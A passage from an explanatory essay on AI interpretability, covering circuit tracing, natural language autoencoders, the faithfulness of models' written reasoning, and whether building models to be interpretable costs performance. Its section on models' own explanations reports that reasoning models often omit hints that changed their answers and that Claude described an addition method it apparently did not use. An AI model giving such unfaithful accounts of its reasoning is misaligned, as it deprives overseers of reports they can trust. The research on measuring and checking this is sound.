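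Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later had to remove the limit. Distance was the wrong thing to distort because it makes a large difference to how much of the pollution each source is responsible for.

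Which features make a difference depends on the question. "The system counts good marks and approves at two" is false about the pair checker, which never counts them. This doesn't matter to an applicant who wants to know whether paying off debts would help, because the answer is the same either way, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know what will happen if a part breaks. The income rule is a bad idealisation even for applicants, because it leaves out two marks that matter as much as income. Rudin's race-based surrogate also fails, because it misstates which features make a difference.

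Fleisher's argument refutes the general claim that a false explanation can't give understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular method gives understanding. Physicists can check the simple gas law against a more accurate theory. But people who explain a black box often use the explanation to find out which features matter, so they can't assume that it distorts only the unimportant ones. They need separate evidence, for example from changing parts of the system and seeing what happens. Sullivan concluded that failed idealisations are common in both feature-importance methods, such as LIME, and counterfactual explanations.

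Readers also need to know that the explanation is an idealisation. Physics students learn when the gas law fails, but a customer who reads "we refused you because of your income" has no reason to suspect that the sentence is only roughly true.

A further objection is that our understanding may not come from the false part of an idealisation. On this view, we learn from the gas law that interactions between particles hardly matter at low pressure, which is true, and pretending that there are none is merely convenient. If so, an explanation could state the true claim directly: "For applicants like you, the history mark made no difference." This would fit the translation definition better, because the explanation would omit things without saying anything false.

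### What the relaxed definition would have to report

The strict definition can work for systems with a simple pattern, such as the bank's. For other systems, only the relaxed version can apply, and Graziani and colleagues require it to keep validity "as much as possible". The fairwashing results show that this requirement is too weak by itself. A company could set a maximum length, list the accounts with nearly the best fidelity, and publish the one that makes the company look best.

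The relaxed version is defensible if every approximation comes with a statement of its error. Besides the average fidelity and the population on which it was measured, readers need to know which kinds of cases the account gets wrong and whether its errors favour a particular group. In the census example, comparing how often the model and the rules predicted a high income for women and for men would have exposed the deception, but only to someone with access to the model's real predictions. The statement should also include the questions for which the account is reliable and any equally good accounts that would answer them differently.

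For the income rule, it might read: "This rule predicts 75% of decisions if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. It is always right when the debt and history marks disagree, and right half the time when they agree. Debt and history matter as much as income, so a rule based on either one alone would do equally well." The bank could have stated the real rule in far fewer words. An approximation is worth having only if it is still simpler than the system when a description of its errors is included.

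## How much is lost when today's language models are put into human terms?

Anyone can list all the errors in an account of the loan system, because it has only eight kinds of applicant. A language model accepts almost any text, so researchers have to measure the loss indirectly, using methods that depend on what they translate. They can replace parts of the model with more readable parts and see whether its output changes. They can turn the model's internal activations into sentences and try to recover the activations from the sentences. They can also check whether the model's own explanation of an answer mentions something known to have influenced that answer. Most published measurements come from models that are small or several generations old.

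### Replacing parts of the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, the activations, through many layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers use neurons to process the information at each token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label.

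*Sparse autoencoders*, which Holland and colleagues used to find candidate concepts in medical data, can also describe the activations at one place in a language model. Each entry in the longer list is a *feature*, and the autoencoder tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' contributions. Training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × a penalty for active features

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps nearly all the features at zero for any given token. Nothing in training rewards features for making sense to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, but many of them do correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical pattern.

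A sparse autoencoder shows what the activations contain at one point in the model, but not how the model calculated them. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored *transcoders*, which use sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a replacement model this way in *Circuit Tracing*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The replacement model replaces every MLP layer with these features and keeps the original attention layers.

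The largest transcoder built for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features.

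To study a single prompt, the researchers add an *error node* at each layer and token that supplies the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's. With this correction and the original's attention patterns, the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. But this match is no evidence that the features explain the output. The income rule would also get every loan decision right if someone corrected each of its mistakes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in circuits built from sparse autoencoders, removing the error nodes severely disrupts the model.

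The analysis produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This test resembles an interchange intervention and is good evidence that Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step, although it also seems to use a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

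Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement by the people who developed the method. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graphs leave out

Sometimes the error nodes hide almost everything. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

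The graphs also don't show why the attention layers move information from one token to another. Given three possible years for the end of the Second World War, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the "B" in the answer back to the "B" in the question, but didn't show how Haiku had recognised 1945 as the right year.

A cross-layer transcoder can make a mechanism look simpler than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the signal step by step.

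Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

More is lost when the researchers make the graph readable. A full graph can have millions of connections, so they remove the less influential ones. They measure the loss with a *completeness score*, which is the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining features account for. In one example, shrinking a graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered this score from 0.87 to 0.58.

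People must then label the features, and the labels can be wrong even in arithmetic. When the researchers checked features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had assigned from ordinary text. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A reader relying on the wrong label would expect the feature to be active for 7 + 8 as well.

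### Have replacement models improved?

According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended circuit tracing. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, applies the method to small open models. It reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, meaning that features rather than error nodes carried about 80% of the influence traced from the prompt to the output.

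The highest match rate is in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), where the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. But the prompts all came from a narrow set of memory tasks, so this doesn't show that the method has improved that much on varied text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, still gives a match rate of about 50% for varied text.

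More accurate rebuilding may not be the right goal. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested transcoders against a much simpler method on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The simpler method keeps only the most active neurons in a layer and trains a small linear correction to the layer's output. It rebuilt the output less accurately than a transcoder did, but changed the model's predictions less. Some of what transcoders capture therefore makes little difference to what the model does.

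They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and almost half of those corresponded to single neurons in the original model. In smaller transcoders, most of the recurring features corresponded to single neurons. It is hard to argue that a feature is part of how the model works if it disappears when the transcoder is retrained from different random values.

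Transcoders still have some advantages. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when both were strongly active, but harder to interpret when both were weakly active. Transcoders were also much better at finding specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the chosen transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while this was true of almost none of the chosen neurons.

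### Turning activations into sentences

People often have another language model label the features, as Holland and colleagues did, and then test how well each label predicts where else the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this test because it describes something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to.

Labels can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues found many features that seemed to mean "say 'during'". But when they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active for all of them. Even perfect labels would give only a list of concepts, which is why *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* calls for whole statements.

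Some newer methods produce sentences directly. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording could change their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also made things up. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

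Their main method, the *natural language autoencoder*, uses no questions. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers record one activation, h, at one token and one layer.
2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives h and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only those paragraphs and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
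4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The distance between h and ĥ gives a direct measure of the loss. The researchers report the share of the variation that survives the round trip,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs the average scores 0. Autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they lost between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. Each covered only one layer.

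### How a description can be fluent and wrong

Recovering the activation doesn't prove that the description is true. If a verbalizer swapped the loan system's "debt" and "history" labels and the reconstructor swapped them back, the round trip would lose nothing, but the text would mislead its readers. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it, and the score measures only how well the text identifies the activation.

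An experiment in August 2026 came close to this extreme. Training a natural language autoencoder normally begins with descriptions that Claude writes by guessing, from the text alone, what a model would be considering at a given point. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, researchers working with Qwen2.5-7B asked Claude to make every statement in these descriptions false. The finished autoencoder scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

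The false descriptions probably worked because they still contained useful clues. Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, even when it invented everything else. The final paragraph of each normal description deals with that token, and an autoencoder that started from only that paragraph scored 0.67.

In another version, every starting description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." This sentence was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor, and training removed it completely within 100 steps. Training apparently removes useless statements quickly but can leave false ones if they help identify the activation.

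The descriptions for larger models are more accurate, but their details are still unreliable. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme of a text were right, compared with 28% about particular people or things and 24% about other details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder also had a lower reconstruction score (0.61) than the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, though the normal version of the Qwen autoencoder made far fewer plausible claims.

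### Checking the descriptions

The score could be misleading if, for example, the two copies have developed a private code with meanings that a reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their paragraphs and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

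A description may also simply repeat the original text. The reconstructor is a copy of the model, so it could recalculate much of the activation from a quotation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on just the last 12 tokens of the original text, without any description, and it scored 0.64. An autoencoder that received the activations for 12 tokens, and often quoted long stretches of the text, scored about 0.8. Reports of a good score should include the score from nearby words alone as a baseline.

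Editing a description tests whether it is connected to what the model does. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, calculated how the edit altered the activation reconstructed from the description, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the method worked only about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but deny that they show whether the model's state is a plan or belief, as the description may suggest, or something else that would respond to the edit in the same way.

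The most convincing check compares the description with evidence from a different method. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

Some descriptions of a model's activations contain information that the model can't give when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text.

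Better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful. After the first 100 training steps, the reconstruction score kept rising while the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar mismatch in work by Slava Chalnev, who developed the idea independently. Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories.

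Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions more accurate, mainly by making them vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary autoencoder named UC Berkeley and Loyola University Chicago. The one trained with the extra reward mentioned only a "likely university setting", which omits more but contains fewer errors. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made claims more accurate with much less vagueness.

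### The model's own explanation

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Hong and Roth found that such explanations help people predict a model's other answers, but this doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

Addition provides a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the attribution graph showed that some features estimated the size of the sum while others worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. Haiku described a correct way to add the numbers, and its explanation would convince most readers, but it doesn't seem to have added them that way.

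Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested written reasoning more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In others, a visual pattern marked the right option in earlier examples, or the answer appeared in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged that influence. After correcting for switches that would have happened by chance, they found that it did so in an average of 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

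Despite these low rates, the rest of the reasoning may still have been faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every short account leaves something out, and a model may write down steps it really used but omit what prompted them. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider option A first, and the model might then find good reasons for choosing A.

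That defence works only if the written reasons also mattered. If the model would have chosen any option the professor favoured, an explanation that mentions only chemistry gives a false impression of why it chose A. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions well, since Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint than when it disclosed it.

The questions may also make models look less faithful than they are on harder tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, so it can leave the hint out of its reasoning, but it may need to write out the intermediate steps to solve a long problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence that written reasoning can omit a decisive influence, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

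Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model used it, and researchers also have to decide what counts as acknowledging it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models from several families. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases according to one automatic judge, but 82.6% according to another. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the judges differed by 43 percentage points. Both overall figures are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and judges, so the increase doesn't show that models have become more open about using hints.

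It also matters which text people read. A rough keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who reads only the answer would usually miss the hint, even when the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

Reading the activations doesn't yet solve this problem. Bazzani and Mossing used descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations to judge whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 steps made these judgements better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, the only way to find out may be to remove the hint and run the model again.

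### Comparing the losses

The main figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

| | Replacement model | Description of an activation | The model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people translate | the calculations in the MLP layers | the activation at one token and layer | the reasons for one answer |
| How they measure loss | how often the next token changes, and the rebuilding error | how much of the activation they can't recover from the text | how often the text omits a hint that changed the answer |
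| Best figure | 50% of next tokens match on varied text (18-layer research model), 98.7% on narrow tasks (0.6-billion-parameter model) | about 80% of the variation recovered (Claude models and Qwen3-8B) | 69.7% or 82.6% of hints acknowledged, depending on the judge (several model families) |
| What stays unmeasured | how attention chooses what to move, and whether the labels are right | whether claims about the model's own processing are true | influences that nobody planted |

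Replacement models come closest to translating a system's "working principles", because they break a calculation into steps that researchers can test on the original model. But only specialists can read the graphs of these steps, and even they learn little from them for most prompts.

Descriptions of activations come closest to putting a model's internal states into "human-understandable language". They don't explain how the model gets from one state to the next, so they cover only part of its working principles.

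A model's own explanation comes closest to translating "outcomes". It is about a particular answer, uses ordinary words, and can help people predict the model's next answer, even when it misdescribes how the model reached the first one.

None of the three meets the condition on validity. The replacement model's match rate measures validity as performance, and the replacement changes half of the harder predictions. The hint test measures one part of truth to the system, whether the explanation includes an influence that researchers already know about. The reconstruction score doesn't measure validity in any of the three senses, since a text full of false statements can score almost as well as an ordinary one.

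## Does building a system to be interpretable make it perform worse?

If "validity" means performance, explaining a finished system doesn't make it perform worse, because the explanation doesn't change the system. Performance suffers only if somebody uses the explanation in place of the system, as with the replacement model that changed half of the harder predictions.

Building a system to be readable is different, because it limits which models training can choose from. If L(f) is the error of a model f on the training data, then

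lowest L among readable models ≥ lowest L among all models

Requiring a model to be interpretable doesn't lower the best achievable performance if one of the best models is interpretable. Only experiments can show how often that happens. The requirement can even improve performance on new data, since a less constrained model may fit chance patterns in the training data.

### The neural network that doctors didn't use

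In the mid-1990s, a project based in Pittsburgh used models to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and the rest could safely stay at home. Rich Caruana, who took part, later described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

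The warning came from a different model, which had learned if-then rules. One of them was the asthma pattern described earlier, that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without it. They died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who should go home would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

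The researchers knew that their data had this kind of weakness. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that one of the databases contained only hospital inpatients. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) stated in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that they therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption clearly fails for patients with asthma.

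Nobody had found the asthma pattern inside the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too, since they had trained on the same kind of records. The researchers could have fixed that fault, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They were more worried about faults they couldn't see. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get extra care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. In the rule system, the researchers could delete a bad rule, and in the logistic regression, they could change the weight on asthma.

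### A readable model, two decades later

Caruana and colleagues returned to the hospital database in 2015 with a more flexible kind of readable model. It calculates a risk score as

score = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β is a constant, each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and each fⱼ is a curve that people can look at. The last sum covers a few pairs of facts that matter in combination, which people can read as heat maps. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs.

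They compared it with other methods on this task and on a larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The scores are AUCs. In the pneumonia task, the AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
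|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | no | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Curves only | yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model did best on pneumonia and practically tied for first on the other task. But the comparison doesn't include a neural network. According to the paper, the 1990s network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, which would be roughly 0.863, so the readable model may not have fully matched it.

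The paper also reports a much wider gap on the project's second database, 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression. This gap overstates how much worse readable models perform. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, found that logistic regression scored 0.828 when it learned from 1,200 patients but only 0.774 with 1,601, and they suspected that their way of selecting variables caused the drop. A set of 35 learned rules scored 0.851 on the same patients, and the network's 0.863 was not significantly better.

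Small differences in performance can still matter when millions of people get a disease. Cooper and colleagues estimated that each one-point drop in the percentage of emergency pneumonia patients admitted to hospital would save the United States about $89 million a year, in 1994 dollars. Making a model readable can also slightly reduce its performance. When Caruana's team replaced continuous measurements with ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54, the readable model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

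### A true account of an unfit model

The 2015 model again learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the pattern was visible on a graph. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, possibly for the same reason. The old rule system had no rule about chest pain, so reading its rules revealed only part of the problem. Caruana believes the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain pattern, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

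The asthma graph represents the model exactly, because the model calculates its score from the graph, but the model is still unfit for deciding who should go home. Caruana (2022) pointed out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that whether a model is fit depends on its use. An insurer wants to know how patients will do under the care they usually get, so the unedited model is correct for that purpose.

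Doctors can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive. This would probably lower its score on the old records, where asthma patients did die less often. The repair therefore restores validity only if "validity" means fitness for treating patients rather than performance on past records.

Testing on more records of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the problem. In the 2005 study, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of those 394 died or had another severe outcome. But 132 of them had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home.

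### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin, who prefers readable models to black boxes explained afterward, denies that there is a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. The claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, like age or income. Rudin argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data once someone has prepared the columns sensibly.

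Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If very many models fit about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

In the loan example, suppose again that applicants with at least two good marks repay and the others default, and that the debt and history marks always agree in the bank's records. Then "approve at two good marks", "approve if debt is low" and "approve if history is clean" all predict repayment perfectly on those records, and the last two rules need only one mark. But the three rules will disagree about a new applicant with low debt and a poor history, even though they did equally well on past data.

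The pneumonia project provides real evidence for both points. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues had eight models pick out the patients most likely to survive, and counted how many of those patients died. The models' error rates were always within one percentage point of one another, although one model had 10 parameters and another about 600. (One percentage point is not negligible here, since the error rates were themselves only a few percent or less.)

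The models often made errors on different patients, though. When five of them each predicted that about 60% of the patients would survive, 144 patients who died had been classed as survivors by at least one model. All five models were wrong about only 33 of these patients, and just one model was wrong about 58. Choosing the readable model from a group of equally accurate ones may therefore leave average accuracy unchanged but still change who gets a wrong prediction.

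Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. A short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than 100 items.

None of this guarantees that a simple model exists for a given table, and Rudin accepts that finding one can take more computing and more expert work. A model built to be interpretable can also be accurate but hard to read. The model for predicting returns to hospital used 3,956 facts about each patient and had 4,456 terms, each with its own graph. It was as accurate as the boosted trees, but that is too many graphs for a person to study. Caruana and colleagues looked at the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients, and acknowledged that six terms don't give a full explanation.

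Images and text are harder than tables because their individual inputs have no useful meaning. A doctor can learn nothing from the brightness of a single pixel, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Somebody first has to turn the pixels into something meaningful, such as "enlarged heart", and that usually requires a neural network. Rudin points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples and perform about as well as ordinary networks. These networks show which parts they treat as similar, but they still use deep layers to calculate the similarity, and people can't easily follow why it is high.

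### Language models with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much performance small language models lose when they are made easier to interpret. They trained transformers on Python code while limiting the number of nonzero weights, the numbers that connect one part of a model to another. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They started with an ordinary "dense" model and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections for people to trace.

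To measure readability, they wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it still met a set standard, freezing each removed part at its average activation. They then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

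The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the place where the text has to end.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the code so far, which suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal. When the researchers tested this, the complete model wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on untested inputs is good evidence that the account describes the system accurately.

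How much capability a model loses by being built to be interpretable depends on what is held fixed. In models with the same total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A sparse model can match a dense one, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run. If "loss" means worse performance, such a model has lost nothing, but a developer with a fixed budget would get a far weaker model by making it sparse.

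The trade-off between performance and interpretability improves with scale, up to a point. When the researchers widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits got smaller. But they had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

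Counting connections is also only a rough measure of whether people can understand a circuit. The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple and checked them by hand, which took about a day each. A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that people could make sense of a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in dense models.

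Gao and colleagues also tried to gain interpretability without losing performance. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, and learned to convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test. If this works on larger models, the sparse model would serve as a post-hoc explanation of the dense model, which would keep its full performance.

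### Language models with built-in concepts

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) call the tradeoff between interpretability and performance "an artefact of model design" and report that their language models match opaque ones without compromising interpretability. Their standard for interpretability develops the group's earlier conditions. The model's concepts must mean what the user's words mean, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in a way the user can follow.

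The experiment compared an ordinary language model with four that use concepts. All five were tiny four-layer models trained on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The concept models used weighted sums of 623 concepts that software had extracted from the text. The only test of language ability was perplexity on stories the models hadn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means a model predicts the next token as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

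The model that used only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of the ordinary model. The paper's own theory explains why this can happen. In the notation of mutual information,

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where Y is the correct next token, Z is the input, C is the concepts and Ŷ is the prediction made from them. The concepts come from the input, so they can't contain more information about the next token than the input does, and they usually contain less.

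The other three concept models therefore add a *residual*, a second component that supplies what the concepts miss:

output = readable part (concepts) + residual (anything else)

In the paper's preferred design, the readable part trains as if the residual didn't exist, so the residual can't take over its work. This design had the lowest perplexity of the four concept models. But according to the results section, adding a residual closes "most of" the gap with the ordinary model, which is a weaker claim than that the models match. The preferred model also had more parameters than the ordinary model, 6.0 million compared with 4.2 million.

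The more serious problem is that the readable part contributes little of the performance. With the residual switched off, perplexity rose to about the level of the concepts-only model. As with the error nodes in circuit tracing, good results with the residual included don't show that the readable part explains much. The readable part meets the requirement that output depend only on concepts, but the full model can't, because the residual is designed to use other information.

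The design gives people some control. Switching a group of related concepts from off to on more than doubled the probability of the matching words. Concepts also influenced predictions about as much with the residual as without it. In a model with an unrestricted residual, they had only about half as much influence, so this design is easier to steer. These results don't show that a fully readable language model can perform as well as an opaque one.

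### What nobody has tested

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in 2026, is the largest publicly available concept-based language model. It has 8 billion parameters, about 33,000 concepts with human labels and 101,000 without. Barbiero and colleagues left out the unlabelled concepts and found that the model's predictions then depended almost entirely on about 500 of the labelled ones. A person could not read that many for every token, and keeping only the 16 most active made the predictions worse. The experiment measured how much the model relies on its concepts, but did not compare its performance with that of an ordinary model trained with the same data and budget.

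Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its total parameter count is about 80 times that of Steerling-8B and roughly 70,000 to 160,000 times that of the models trained on children's stories.

For tables of meaningful measurements, making a model readable often reduces its performance little or not at all. For small language models the penalty is large, whether researchers measure it in computing or in perplexity. Nobody seems to have measured it for the models that people now use to write software and prove theorems, and the results from small models don't settle what would happen there. Wider sparse models improved in both performance and readability, but Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that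 have no simple description.

A fair test would train a readable model and an ordinary one on the same data with the same computing budget, then compare them on difficult tasks as well as on predicting text. It would also measure the readable model's performance with any residual switched off.
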